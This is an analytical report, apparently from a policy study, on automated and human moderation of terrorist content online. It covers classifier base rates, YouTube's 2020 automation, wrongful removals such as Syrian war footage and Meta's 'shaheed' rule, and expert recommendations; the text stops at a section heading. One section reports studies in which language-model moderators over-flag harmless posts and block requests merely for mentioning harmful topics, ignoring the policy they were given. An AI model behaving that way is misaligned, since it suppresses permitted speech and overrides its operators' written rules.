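In February 2018, the British government unveiled a classifier that the company ASI Data Science had built with £600,000 of public money and trained on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. According to the Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the classifier could detect 94% of the group's propaganda with 99.995% accuracy.

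Even with those numbers, many of the tool's flags can be wrong if very few of the videos users upload are propaganda. Suppose that users upload a million videos and 100 of them are Islamic State propaganda. The tool catches 94 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.005% of the other 999,900, or about 50. Of its 144 flags, 94 (65%) are right. If only ten of the million are propaganda, the tool catches about nine and still wrongly flags about 50, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

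| Propaganda videos per million | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 95% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 9.4 | 50 | 16% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes from row to row, because almost all of the million videos are something else in every case. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. In their terms, the tool's recall, the share of propaganda it catches, stays at 94% throughout, while its precision, the share of its flags that are right, collapses as propaganda gets rarer. In general:

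precision = (recall × p) ÷ (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

where p is the proportion of uploads that are propaganda.

The calculation assumes that the 99.995% figure applies only to videos that are not Islamic State propaganda. Graham Cluley's *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos* supports this, reporting that ASI, the developer, said the tool typically flagged 0.005% of other uploads. If the figure applied to all videos instead, the results would be almost the same, with 68% of flags correct in the first example and 16% in the second.

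Accuracy is a poor measure of tools that look for something as rare as terrorist content. If 100 videos in a million are propaganda, a program that labels every video harmless is 99.99% accurate, even though it catches none of the propaganda. For this reason, Shenkman and colleagues call claims such as "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless and recommend reporting precision and recall.

Another problem with the Home Office's figure is that it came from a random sample of videos, most of which presumably looked nothing like propaganda. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* asked ASI whether the tool made more mistakes with footage of the war in Syria. John Gibson of ASI said the company had trained it intensively not to, but he did not know whether it did. If 1,000 of the million videos showed the war and all 50 wrong flags fell among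 them, the tool would wrongly flag 5% of war footage, and the Home Office could still truthfully report 99.995%.

The other problem is that the 65% is the share of flags that correctly identify Islamic State videos, and the share that correctly identify terrorist content would be lower. The tool analysed sound and pictures to determine whether a video was the group's propaganda. If a war crimes archive uploaded an official Islamic State video, the test would presumably count a flag as correct, although Article 1(3) of the 2021 EU regulation may well protect the upload.

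The government also understated how much human review the tool would require. It first said that only 50 videos in a million would need review, but reviewers would have to check every flagged video to find the ones flagged wrongly. In the example with 100 propaganda videos, they would have to check 144. The Home Office and ASI admitted the mistake to Channel 4 FactCheck.

On a site with five million uploads a day, the tool would wrongly flag about 250 videos, which a modest team could check every day along with the real propaganda. A classifier can therefore be excellent for detecting propaganda even if most of its flags are wrong, but it would be unfit to decide what to remove. ASI said that a person would decide on anything the software flagged, but the Home Office also advertised that platforms could build it into the upload process and stop most propaganda before it reached the internet.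 To do both, a platform would have to hold each flagged video until someone had watched it.

The Home Office tool had an easy target because it looked for polished videos from one group's media offices. Broader categories produce many more wrong flags. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API (a service that scores how toxic a text is) and the language model GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. Precision was low even when the models flagged only the tweets they had scored highest, and lowering the threshold added many false positives. The specialised classifiers still consistently ranked hateful tweets near the top, which made them useful for deciding what a person should read first.

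The researchers then simulated a system in which moderators read the tweets with the highest combined scores for hatefulness and early engagement. About 1,000 moderators were enough to greatly reduce users' exposure to hate speech in German. In Arabic it took at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the software was worse at finding the hateful ones. These numbers do not apply to terrorist content, which is less common than hate speech and easier to define. But a gap between languages would matter there too, because much of what platforms have to judge is in Arabic.

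### YouTube without its reviewers, 2020

In the spring of 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and relied more heavily on software. This was close to an experiment, though YouTube had not planned it as one. The software is now more than six years old, so its error rates are out of date, but few companies have shown so publicly what happens when reviewers leave the process.

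YouTube's software normally flagged videos and sent them to human reviewers. When far fewer reviewers were available during Covid-19, the company could limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online, or it could let the software remove more videos without review. YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose the second option, knowing that it would remove some videos that broke no rules.

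From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11,401,696 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*. YouTube said this was more than double the previous quarter's total. It deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals of videos that its systems suspected of breaking the rules in these areas more than tripled. It acknowledged that this meant removing more videos there that its rules allowed.

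TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Removals only roughly doubled, so YouTube acknowledged more mistakes per video removed.

Users appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and YouTube reinstated about half of those videos. People whose videos broke no rules were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all removals was probably lower than half. The reinstated videos amount to about 1.4% of everything YouTube removed that quarter. That figure is best read as a minimum, because some people whose videos were removed by mistake will not have appealed. The true share of mistaken removals was somewhere between 1.4% and 50%, probably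 much nearer the lower end, and YouTube's figures do not allow a more precise estimate.

The appeal figures are even less informative about extremism specifically, because they cover all categories together and extremist videos were a small part of the total. The largest categories were child safety (3.8 million videos), spam (3.2 million) and nudity (1.7 million), according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

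When YouTube lost reviewers, it also chose to remove videos more broadly, so some of the extra mistakes came from that choice and would have happened with any software. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost a user their channel, for videos that nobody had reviewed. That may have given users less reason to appeal. Still, 42% of the removed videos came down before anyone had watched them, which is what governments had been asking for.

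YouTube said that in normal times, each quarter, its reviewers found that millions of the videos its software had flagged broke no rules. Software acting alone might not have removed all of these, because a platform can set a low threshold for flagging when people check the results. But the number gives an idea of how much work the reviewers had been doing, and of why YouTube could not simply remove everything its software flagged.

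### Language models that apply a written policy

A large language model doesn't need labelled examples for each rule, because it can work from a policy that the platform's staff write in ordinary language. The platform's software sends the model the policy along with each post's text and often its images. The model returns a label for whether the post breaks the policy, sometimes with a reason or a probability. The software then acts on this output, for example by removing the post or sending it to a reviewer. Staff can change a rule by rewriting the policy, whereas a conventional classifier might need new examples and retraining.

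This tool has the best chance of the three of distinguishing a news report from propaganda. The policy can include the exemption for journalism, and the platform can supply the caption, the account's description and the replies along with the footage. If the platform sends only the footage, the model has no more information than the Home Office's classifier had. People therefore still make important decisions beforehand when they word the policy, choose how much context to supply and decide what happens after each answer. The company that trained the model has also made decisions, and the platform may not know what they were.

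Those earlier decisions can interfere with the policy. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested whether models apply the criterion they are given. One criterion covered expressions related to extremism, violence and similar subjects, but only if they were explicit, repeated, severe or dominant in the content. Some models flagged inoffensive material anyway. Under another criterion, models blocked requests merely for mentioning a harmful procedure. The paper concludes that models sometimes apply broad safety habits instead of the criterion. A platform that writes an exemption for journalism therefore also has to test whether the model applies it, preferably on news reports that quote and show terrible things.

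*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured both kinds of error. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged harmless items at an average rate of 32.9%. Four models built specifically for moderation all did better, but they could miss more of the harmful material outside the categories they were designed for. Fewer false alarms can come with more missed harmful material. For example, one model with few false alarms passed the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur, while two other models correctly flagged it. A coded joke about a past attack could be missed in the same way.

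A tool with a false-alarm rate of 32.9% would be unusable in practice, because it would wrongly flag about 329,000 of every million harmless posts. But the items in such tests are usually trickier than ordinary posts, and the models in *Safety-Flag* include small ones from 2023 and 2024, such as Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and may well do much better. Still, terrorist content is so rare that nearly all posts are harmless, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 wrong flags per million posts, 20 times as many as the Home Office tool.

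Studies of extremist material have used different definitions from those in law. *Assessing Large Language Models for Online Extremism Research* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is about identifying extremist posts in the United States. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the coded language extremists use among themselves, drew partly on Counter, a dataset of mainly jihadist and alt-right posts in English, French and Arabic. The study defines "radical" content as anything that expresses a radical perspective in opposition to a political, social or religious system. Much lawful political speech fits that definition, so a model could identify radical posts perfectly and still be poor at identifying terrorist content. *IYKYK* also notes that the concepts behind radicalisation vary with the language, the ideology and the forum, so good results on English posts from one forum may not hold for Arabic posts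 from another.

None of these studies measures how often a model wrongly flags a news report or an archive's copy of a propaganda video as terrorist content under the EU definition. This gap matters because that error is the most important one here, and language models are the tools most likely to reduce it.

It would also help to know how often people misjudge the same posts. *Safety-Flag* and similar tests treat human labels as the correct answers, so a model is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with a label, even if the label is mistaken. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) offers a rough comparison from the social network Bluesky, which uses both people and software to moderate. Two of the researchers independently reviewed posts, including their images, under Bluesky's own categories. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be unsafe, so they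 disagreed with about one decision in six. They also judged 2.7% of a random selection of posts to be unsafe, and concluded that harmful material can escape the combined system. The posts covered all kinds of harm, not only terrorism, and the two researchers could be wrong too. Even so, a language model that makes some mistakes could still improve on Bluesky's system.

### What a "proactive detection rate" measures

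Platforms often report a different number, the proactive detection rate, which is the share of the items they acted on that they had found before any user reported them. For terrorist content, the rate was about 98% on Facebook and above 90% on YouTube and X, according to figures that Macdonald and colleagues collected in 2023. The rate does not measure how often the tools are right or how much of all terrorist content they find, though readers can easily mistake it for either.

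Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, of which its software found 900 and users reported 100. Its published proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the software found, is 90%. The platform then lowers the software's threshold for removal, and the software removes another 1,000 posts, all of them news reports. The software has now found 1,900 of the 2,000 removed posts, so the published rate improves to 95% even though all the extra removals were mistakes.

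The rate also doesn't measure what the tools miss, because it leaves out any post that neither the software nor a user flags. Nobody who watched the Christchurch attack live reported the video, and if a similar video were never flagged at all, a platform's rate would stay at 98%.

The 98% proactive rate shows that software finds most of the material removed, but it doesn't measure how many removals are wrong. Facebook removed more than 56 million items of terrorist propaganda in 2022. If 1% of those removals were wrong, it made more than 560,000 mistakes, and if 10% were wrong, it made more than 5.6 million.

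To find out how often its tools are wrong, a platform could do what the researchers did with Bluesky and have people re-examine two random samples, one of posts it removed and one of posts it left up. The first would show how many removals were mistakes, and the second would show how much terrorist content the platform missed. Reviewing the first sample would take little work, but the second would have to be very large, because if ten posts in a million are terrorist content, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 to find one.

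## What lawful material has been removed by mistake?

No major platform publishes how often it wrongly removes lawful posts as terrorist content, so most of what outsiders know comes from individual cases. These cases came to light because an archive kept a list of its links, a company paid for a review, or an organisation was well enough known to complain in public, so they are not a fair sample. They are more useful for working out how the mistakes happen and whether a person checking each item before removal would have prevented them.

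### Footage of the Syrian war

In 2017 YouTube began removing large numbers of Syrian war videos that its software had flagged as extremist. By May 2019 it had terminated thousands of Syrian channels that documented human rights violations, according to *Caught in the Net* (Al Jaloud, Al Khatib et al., 2019), a joint publication of three advocacy groups. The channels included those of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights and the Aleppo Media Center. At least 206,077 videos of violations had become unavailable since 2011, including 381 that showed airstrikes on hospitals and other medical facilities.

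Later counts were higher. Syrian Archive, which preserves such material, estimated that more than 360,000 (21%) of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued by June 2020 were gone. Almost 12% of the about one million tweets it had logged were also missing. Human Rights Watch rechecked the social-media evidence it had cited in its reports since 2007 and found that 11% was gone.

These figures count all missing items, not just wrongful removals. A video also disappears when the uploader deletes it or closes the account, which people in a war zone may have good reason to do. The count of 206,077 also starts six years before the removals of 2017. YouTube clearly removed many videos by mistake, but the number could be well below any of these totals.

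It is also unclear how much people were involved in the removals. Moderators normally reviewed what YouTube's software flagged, but Al Jaloud and colleagues report that in 2018 automated processes removed 73% of flagged videos before anyone could view them. If the software acted alone, review by a moderator who read Arabic and knew the Aleppo Media Center would probably have saved its channel. But if moderators approved the removals, human review before removal was already in place and did not prevent the mistake.

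Even the most careful review would have removed some of the lost evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan accused of killing 33 people or ordering their deaths. The evidence for seven of the incidents came largely from videos on his own social-media profiles. Moderators are usually right to remove such videos, but the court still needs them. In *Social Media Platforms Remove War Crimes Evidence* (2020), Human Rights Watch said it was understandable that platforms remove content that incites or promotes violence, but asked them to archive it for investigators.

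An archive would also help when the uploader cannot appeal. A platform is very unlikely to restore a wrongly deleted video if the person who posted it has died, is in prison or has no access to email, and all of these are common in a war.

### Meta in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Meta later commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to review its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts during the crisis. BSR published the review in September 2022.

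The best-known mistake involved the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people used to post about Israeli police entering the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, on 7 May. Four days later, it emerged that Meta was hiding the hashtag from search results. A worker in Meta's outsourced operations, rather than a classifier, had made the mistake. The worker had taken terms from an updated US Treasury list, which included an armed group called the Al Aqsa Brigade, and had added the hashtag to a blocklist that software then applied to every search.

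A second person checking additions to the blocklist would probably have helped, and BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve any keywords that contractors add. Having a person review each post would not have helped, because nobody was making decisions about individual posts.

Meta also removed Arabic posts by mistake, more often per user than Hebrew posts. BSR gave no figures, because Meta's data was not good enough for formal publication and nobody knew how many posts in either language broke the rules. BSR did not measure whether Meta's classifiers made more errors in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, but it listed this as a possible cause for Meta to investigate, and elsewhere in the review called it likely. Another possible cause was that Meta had sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta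 had too few reviewers in both languages.

Software and people probably both contributed to these mistakes, so human review before removal would have prevented only some of them. A reviewer from Morocco may misread a Palestinian idiom just as a classifier does. And with ten times the usual number of cases, requiring that review would have left real incitement online while it waited in the queue.

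A wrongful removal could also affect a user after the crisis, because it could add a strike to the user's account that stayed unless the user appealed successfully. A strike made the account harder to find or restricted what its owner could do. BSR found what it called unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no sign that Meta had meant to harm any group.

In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, Meta launched a system that sends each Arabic post to the moderators most likely to understand its dialect, according to Meta (2025). The company expects this to reduce errors but gave no figures. It also ended its work on giving users more specific reasons for strikes, saying it already does so in the vast majority of cases.

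### The word "shaheed"

Arabic speakers use the word *shaheed*, usually translated as "martyr", for people who die in a war, in an accident or while performing a religious duty, and for the victims of terrorist attacks. It is also a first name. Meta used to remove any post it found that applied the word to someone on its list of dangerous organisations and individuals. The list is confidential but at least as extensive as the US government lists from which it partly derives. Meta presumed the word was always praise in such posts and did not allow its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. According to Meta, the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

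Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not settle on a new one. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation, for an opinion. The board published *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* in March 2024, and a majority found the rule far too broad. Under the rule, Meta could remove a resident's complaint about the state of a road if the road's name honoured a listed person as a "shaheed". It could also remove a human rights defender's post condemning the execution of such a person without trial.

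Prior human review would have changed little here, because Meta had instructed its moderators to remove these posts. A moderator who understood that a post was about a road would still have had to delete it. The people who wrote the rule had made it simple enough to apply to very large numbers of posts, and Meta accepted that it was removing speech that posed no risk of harm.

In 2017, Facebook mistakenly removed an Emirati journalist's picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah with a rainbow flag laid over it. The picture mocked Hezbollah's popularity with parts of the political left. Al Jaloud and colleagues blame human moderators, who had instructions to remove most images of known terrorist leaders' faces.

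The number of posts that Meta wrongly removed over the word "shaheed" is unknown. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Oversight Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two of them supported Hamas. However, the researchers could see only the posts that Meta had left up. Nearly all of those described Palestinian casualties and mentioned no listed group or person, so the rule did not apply to them. The study is good evidence that the word usually has nothing to do with praising terrorists, but it provides little evidence about the posts that Meta removed.

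The board recommended that Meta remove such a post only if it breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon;
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or that others should;
- a reference to an attack on Meta's list of violent events.

Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation should apply.

A minority of the board disagreed. Some members pointed out that terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, which may help them recruit, and thought this danger justified the ban even though it limited free expression. Others favoured caution because there was too little data on either the harm or the mistaken removals. The majority answered that no research had shown that the word causes violence, and that Meta's rules against glorification and incitement would remain. Meta reported in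 *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) that it had tested the narrower rule on a sample of real posts and agreed in July 2024 to adopt it.

### A fact-checker's video on TikTok

In the spring of 2026 TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker from the British organisation Full Fact explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok cited a rule against threats, glorifying violence and promoting crime, so the case is not strictly about terrorist content, but it involves the same confusion between discussing violence and encouraging it.

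TikTok removed a Full Fact video and said automated systems had detected it. Full Fact appealed and lost. TikTok cancelled the strike on Full Fact's account after the organisation completed a short quiz about the guidelines. TikTok restored the video and blamed a moderation error only after Full Fact published *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026).

Of these mistakes, this is the one that human review before removal would most likely have prevented. A reviewer would not need to know a rare dialect or understand armed groups to see that a fact-checker was giving advice. But Full Fact never learned whether a person had looked at the video at any stage, including the appeal, so a human reviewer may have made the same mistake.

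### Why the mistakes fall unevenly

FRA found in 2026 that Muslims and Arabic speakers run a higher risk of wrongful removal, while platforms pay too little attention to right-wing terrorist content. The finding relies mainly on interviews with experts. Removal orders focus heavily on jihadist material, which is consistent with the finding but doesn't prove it. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the deadliest, so one would expect many of the orders to concern them, and the orders may all have been correct. To show that mistakes fall unevenly, one would need to know what share of each group's lawful posts platforms remove. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its classifiers in a form comparable across languages or regions, but Meta declined.

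The causes are better understood than the size of the problem. One cause is that authorities and platforms rely on lists of terrorist organisations, which contain many jihadist groups and few right-wing ones. This can produce unequal results even if a tool is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose 10% of the lawful posts in one community mention a listed group, because the group governs the area or is fighting there, and only 0.5% do in another. If the tool wrongly removes 5% of lawful posts that mention a listed group and no other lawful posts, the first community loses one lawful post in 200 and the second one in 4,000.

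Hamas is a listed group that also governed Gaza, and in 2021 Meta's ban on praising listed groups made no exception for their work in government. BSR concluded that this kept Palestinians from sharing the kinds of political opinions that Israelis could share freely.

Experts from civil society and academia told FRA that concentrating on listed groups generally reduces the risk to lawful speech, presumably because it leaves officials and moderators less to interpret. But lists also cause platforms to miss things, because a designation identifies a group without explaining how to recognise its posts. GNET's *Neither Terrorist nor Criminal* (2026), an article from a research network on extremism and technology, uses the example of the eight Latin American cartels and gangs that the United States designated as terrorist organisations in February 2025.

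Routing posts to the wrong reviewers also causes mistaken removals by putting errors into the training data. A reviewer who doesn't know Palestinian Arabic misreads a phrase as a threat and marks the post as a violation. The company uses that label to train its classifier, which then flags other posts containing the phrase. Those posts go to reviewers who also don't know the dialect, and they repeat the mistake, adding more bad labels. BSR thought it likely that Meta's Arabic classifiers had reproduced reviewers' errors in this way. Hebrew has less of this problem because it is more standardised and most of its speakers live in one country, so reviewers tend to know both the language and the context.

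Adding prior human review to such a system could make it look more reliable without improving its decisions, because the reviewers would make the same errors as the software for the same reasons. Sending each post to someone who understands the dialect would correct the individual decision and, over time, the training data.

Classifiers can also flag a post merely because it mentions a group of people. Earlier FRA research found that software for detecting offensive speech easily overreacted to words such as "Muslim" and "Jew". Posts by or about the people a hate speech rule is supposed to protect are then among the most likely to be removed.

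### Do users censor themselves?

Most of the civil society and academic experts FRA interviewed believed that excessive removals lead people to say less. Some cited testimony from members of migrant communities in EU countries, who said they avoided certain subjects, changed spellings or used symbols to get past moderation, or withdrew from activism because they feared others would take them for supporters of terrorism. One expert said that people could hardly discuss events in Lebanon without mentioning Hezbollah, and many were limiting what they posted for fear of losing their accounts.

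Users may reasonably have stayed well away from the subject of dangerous organisations. Meta applied severe strikes for breaches of its rules on them, users could lose their accounts after a few such strikes, and they could not see who was on the list. The Oversight Board likewise thought that media organisations "may be wary" of reporting on listed groups.

This evidence is weak, though. FRA acknowledges that the effect is hard to measure. Much of the testimony is second-hand, comes through organisations that campaign on the issue, and doesn't separate fear of the platform from fear of the police. Changed spellings are better evidence because others can observe them, but people who change a spelling are still posting. The board's phrase about the media is a prediction, and the board named no newsroom that had dropped a story.

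Researchers could use the "shaheed" decision to test the claim. If people had been avoiding the word, they should have used it more in news reports and neutral discussion after Meta relaxed the rule, compared with similar words whose treatment did not change. Researchers would need Meta's help, because they would have to count the posts it removed as well as those that stayed up. Until someone does this, we can say that some users censor themselves, but not how many or how much.

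### Terrorist material that stayed up

Platforms also leave up material they should remove. BSR found that in May 2021 Meta missed incitement to violence against Israelis and praise of Hamas, some of it from Palestinian political authorities. It missed more in Hebrew than in Arabic, largely because it had no working Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. BSR also heard reports of right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis.

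Meta removed too much lawful speech in Arabic, where it had a classifier, and left more dangerous speech online in Hebrew, where it depended more on people. Other things also differed, including the influence of the terrorist lists, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Still, human review before removal can only address posts that a person or a system has already found.

A different complaint is that platforms knowingly leave propaganda up because a news organisation posted it. *From bin Laden to Hamas*, a 2026 opinion piece in JNS, sets out the case made by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online. CyberWell says it has repeatedly documented news accounts posting Hamas's attack footage, hostage videos and long speeches unedited, and it names Al Jazeera, RT, TRT and Al Arabiya among the leading offenders. In *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating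 Glorification of Violence*, CyberWell had also objected to the "shaheed" opinion because it expected the change to let prohibited content remain online.

The opinion piece doesn't count such videos or their viewers, so the scale is uncertain. Its point is still a good one, because hostage footage can terrorise a family just as much when a news channel posts it as when Hamas does, and a channel with millions of followers spreads it much further. CyberWell wants platforms to require meaningful editing and context before they treat such a post as journalism, and to stop recommending posts that leave the propaganda largely intact.

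A human reviewer could apply that test much better than software that trusts certain accounts. But the test would disadvantage people who film or collect evidence in a war, since they often post it uncut and with little commentary. A reviewer who applied it strictly would remove Hamas's hostage video from the news channel, and might also remove an execution video that a Syrian archive had posted to help identify the killers.

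## What have expert bodies recommended?

Nearly all the expert bodies that have studied the removal of terrorist content want people involved, but hardly any want a person to decide on every item before it is removed. Most ask for people to audit the software or hear users' appeals after a removal. These bodies can only advise, except for Meta's Oversight Board, because Meta has promised to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts.

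### The Council of Europe's doubts about human review

VOX-Pol's extract on extremist content came from *Algorithms and Human Rights* (2018), a Council of Europe study. The Council is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. The committee that prepared the study had six academics, five officials (from Germany, Latvia, Russia, Slovenia and Switzerland), a practising lawyer and the head of an internet policy organisation. They wrote in their own name, so their opinions are not necessarily the Council's official policy.

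The committee doubted that putting a person in the process changes much by itself. A moderator who lacks the time, context or skills to judge a case may formally decide to remove a post but only "rubber stamp" what the software has prepared. Nobody can then give a reasoned argument for the removal, which makes it harder for the user to contest. The committee added that large platforms had often claimed that people removed all content, when much of the process was automated.

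It also described human and automated decisions as different, each with its own biases and errors, and said that too little research existed to say which were better. One advantage people have is that they can notice when a rule covers a case but applying it would be wrong. A complaint about a road named after a listed "shaheed" would be an example, although Meta's old rule did not let its moderators act on what they noticed.

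The study ends with nine conclusions, none of which requires a person to decide on each removal. The committee wanted independent audits and certification of automated systems, clear explanations of how the systems reach decisions, and redress for people they harm. It also held that states should not impose a general obligation on platforms to monitor posts by automated means, because such monitoring invades privacy and discourages people from speaking. It wrote that automation should not take place in areas where it is inappropriate from a human rights perspective, but did not name those areas.

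The committee's reasons concerning extremist material were that software could not detect irony or critical analysis, and that even trained people found such material hard to identify. The first reason has weakened since 2018, because language models can process far more context than the filters used then. The second still applies, and it is as much a reason not to rely on human reviewers as not to rely on software.

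According to a Council of Europe meeting report, the same experts worked on a draft recommendation about internet intermediaries, including platforms. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the non-binding recommendation in March 2018. In it, the committee asks companies to ensure human review where appropriate, because automated tools have a limited ability to assess context. Companies can judge when review is appropriate and whether it comes before or after removal. The European Commission, which was demanding removal within an hour, was firmer about human review in its own recommendation that month. It called for human checks at least wherever a platform had to assess context in detail.

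The ministers were stricter with governments. As FRA points out, they recommended that public authorities not pressure platforms through non-legal means, and referrals come close to this when a platform knows that a removal order may follow.

Later texts from the Council of Europe are more general. In 2020 the Council's ministers adopted a recommendation on algorithms of all kinds, which Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts recommendation on human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* summarises as a call for effective and predictable laws. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has asked social media companies to give moderators comprehensive training and adequate working conditions, including mental healthcare. Better training would address the expert committee's worry about reviewers who lack the skills to judge content, but it would not give reviewers more time.

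### The UN rapporteurs and upload filters

UN special rapporteurs are independent experts whom the Human Rights Council appoints to investigate a subject. They can publish reports and write to governments and companies, but nobody is obliged to follow their advice.

In an April 2018 report on content moderation, David Kaye, then the rapporteur on freedom of expression, recommended that companies apply human rights standards at every stage of their work and become radically more transparent (Kaye, 2018). On automation, WITNESS's *New United Nations report calls on companies to take a human rights* (2018) quotes his recommendation that moderation technology be "rigorously audited" and developed with broad input from users and civil society. This is human oversight of the system. An audit could have shown that YouTube's software was removing too many Syrian videos, but it would not by itself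 have restored the Aleppo Media Center's channel.

In December 2018 Kaye and two other rapporteurs, Joseph Cannataci (privacy) and Fionnuala Ní Aoláin (human rights in counter-terrorism), wrote a joint letter about the Commission's proposal for what became the 2021 EU regulation. EDRi's *Terrorist Content Regulation* (2018), a summary by a network of digital rights groups, reports that the rapporteurs had serious concerns about the proposal's definitions and the powers and duties it gave national authorities. They also objected to filters that decide on a post before it appears. A letter from other campaigners, which APC published, quotes the rapporteurs' complaint of "insufficient consideration" for human rights.

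The rapporteurs object to filters largely because filters cannot take context into account. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, made the same argument in an open letter and cited the rapporteurs in support.

Of all these bodies, the rapporteurs came closest to rejecting what governments had asked for, because Theresa May and later the signatories of the Christchurch Call wanted platforms to block known material at upload. But opposing upload filters is different from demanding that a person decide on every removal. Without using an upload filter, a platform could publish every post and have software delete those it identifies as terrorist content ten seconds later. The software would still be unable to take context into account.

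Ní Aoláin also wrote to Facebook about its definitions of terrorism. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, she was concerned that it was unclear how the company decided that someone belonged to a terrorist group, and whether that person could meaningfully challenge the decision. Such a challenge would be a later human review of a listing instead of a post, and it could matter more than an ordinary appeal because one mistaken listing can lead to the removal of everything that praises or supports the person.

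### FRA's twelve opinions

FRA advises the EU's institutions and member states on fundamental rights but has no power over them. It has dealt with the regulation twice. FRA's *Proposal for a Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online* (2019), a legal opinion requested by the European Parliament, identified risks to fundamental rights in the draft and suggested further safeguards. Legislators then changed the draft considerably, but many others had also criticised it, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to FRA.

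For the January 2026 report, the Commission asked FRA to examine how the regulation works in practice. FRA's 62 interviewees were officials who apply the regulation, platform staff, and experts from civil society and academia. Platform staff were the smallest group, and FRA partly made up for this by interviewing outside experts who had worked in moderation, some of them for major platforms. It also did some desk research on all 27 member states and obtained information from Europol.

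Few interviewees had experience of specific measures, and nobody had yet challenged a removal order in court. The interviews are therefore fairly good evidence of how officials and platforms handle orders, but weak evidence of whether the remedies work.

FRA drew up 12 opinions, its term for recommendations. These points bear most directly on who decides:

- Member states could arrange for effective oversight while an authority is preparing a removal order, for example by having an outside body approve it.
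- A platform with a duly justified concern that an item is not terrorist content should have an effective way to challenge the order before removing the item.
- When an order comes from another member state, the authority in the platform's own country should scrutinise it systematically.
- Platforms should have to tell users why an item came down and how to challenge the order, without waiting for users to ask.
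- The Commission should explain how platforms can take specific measures without general monitoring, and authorities should check what those measures do to fundamental rights.

FRA also asked for a review of the definition, including its reference to glorification, and for published figures on referrals. Other opinions concern training, discrimination and the neglect of right-wing material.

The biggest change proposed by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) would be to let platforms object to a removal order before complying with it. At present, a platform that thinks an order is wrong has to remove the item first and challenge the order afterwards. Under FRA's proposal, someone outside the authority that issued the order could assess the item while it was still online and prevent a wrongful removal. FRA did not specify who would rule on the objection or how quickly. If the ruling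 took a week, a platform could keep a recruitment video online for that week by raising a plausible doubt.

Large platforms would probably use such a right. Staff at some of them told FRA that they already try to assess items within the hour. One said they often need to ask the authority for its reasoning, but usually have to remove the item before getting an answer. Small platforms are less likely to object. FRA found that they tend to defer completely to the authorities, and an interviewee from one small company said the risk of fines discourages such companies from questioning an order. An archive would then have a better chance of keeping its video on YouTube than on a small file-sharing site.

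Checks by the authority before it issues a removal order would protect users. In several member states, the authority can first consult the bodies responsible for media independence. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) lists this as a promising practice, though no member state requires it. Consultation would help most in cases such as an execution video on a news channel, where a counter-terrorism officer may know the armed group well but know very little about press standards.

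FRA was much less demanding about the removals that platforms make on their own initiative, which are the vast majority. It concluded in the body of its report that thorough human review of what automated tools detect is necessary to avoid over-blocking some content, but it did not recommend this in any of its 12 opinions. In the closest ones, it asked for guidance on specific measures and for the Commission to act to make platforms respect the right to non-discrimination.

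One reason for this restraint may be that the regulation does not govern platforms' own rules in general. Another may be that several interviewees described human reviewers as too short of time, training and language skills to be a good safeguard. Some questioned the push for more human moderation until companies had improved those conditions. FRA's researchers had come to share the suspicion that the Council of Europe's committee voiced in 2018, this time with testimony from people who had done the work.

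### What counter-terrorism researchers mean by a hybrid system

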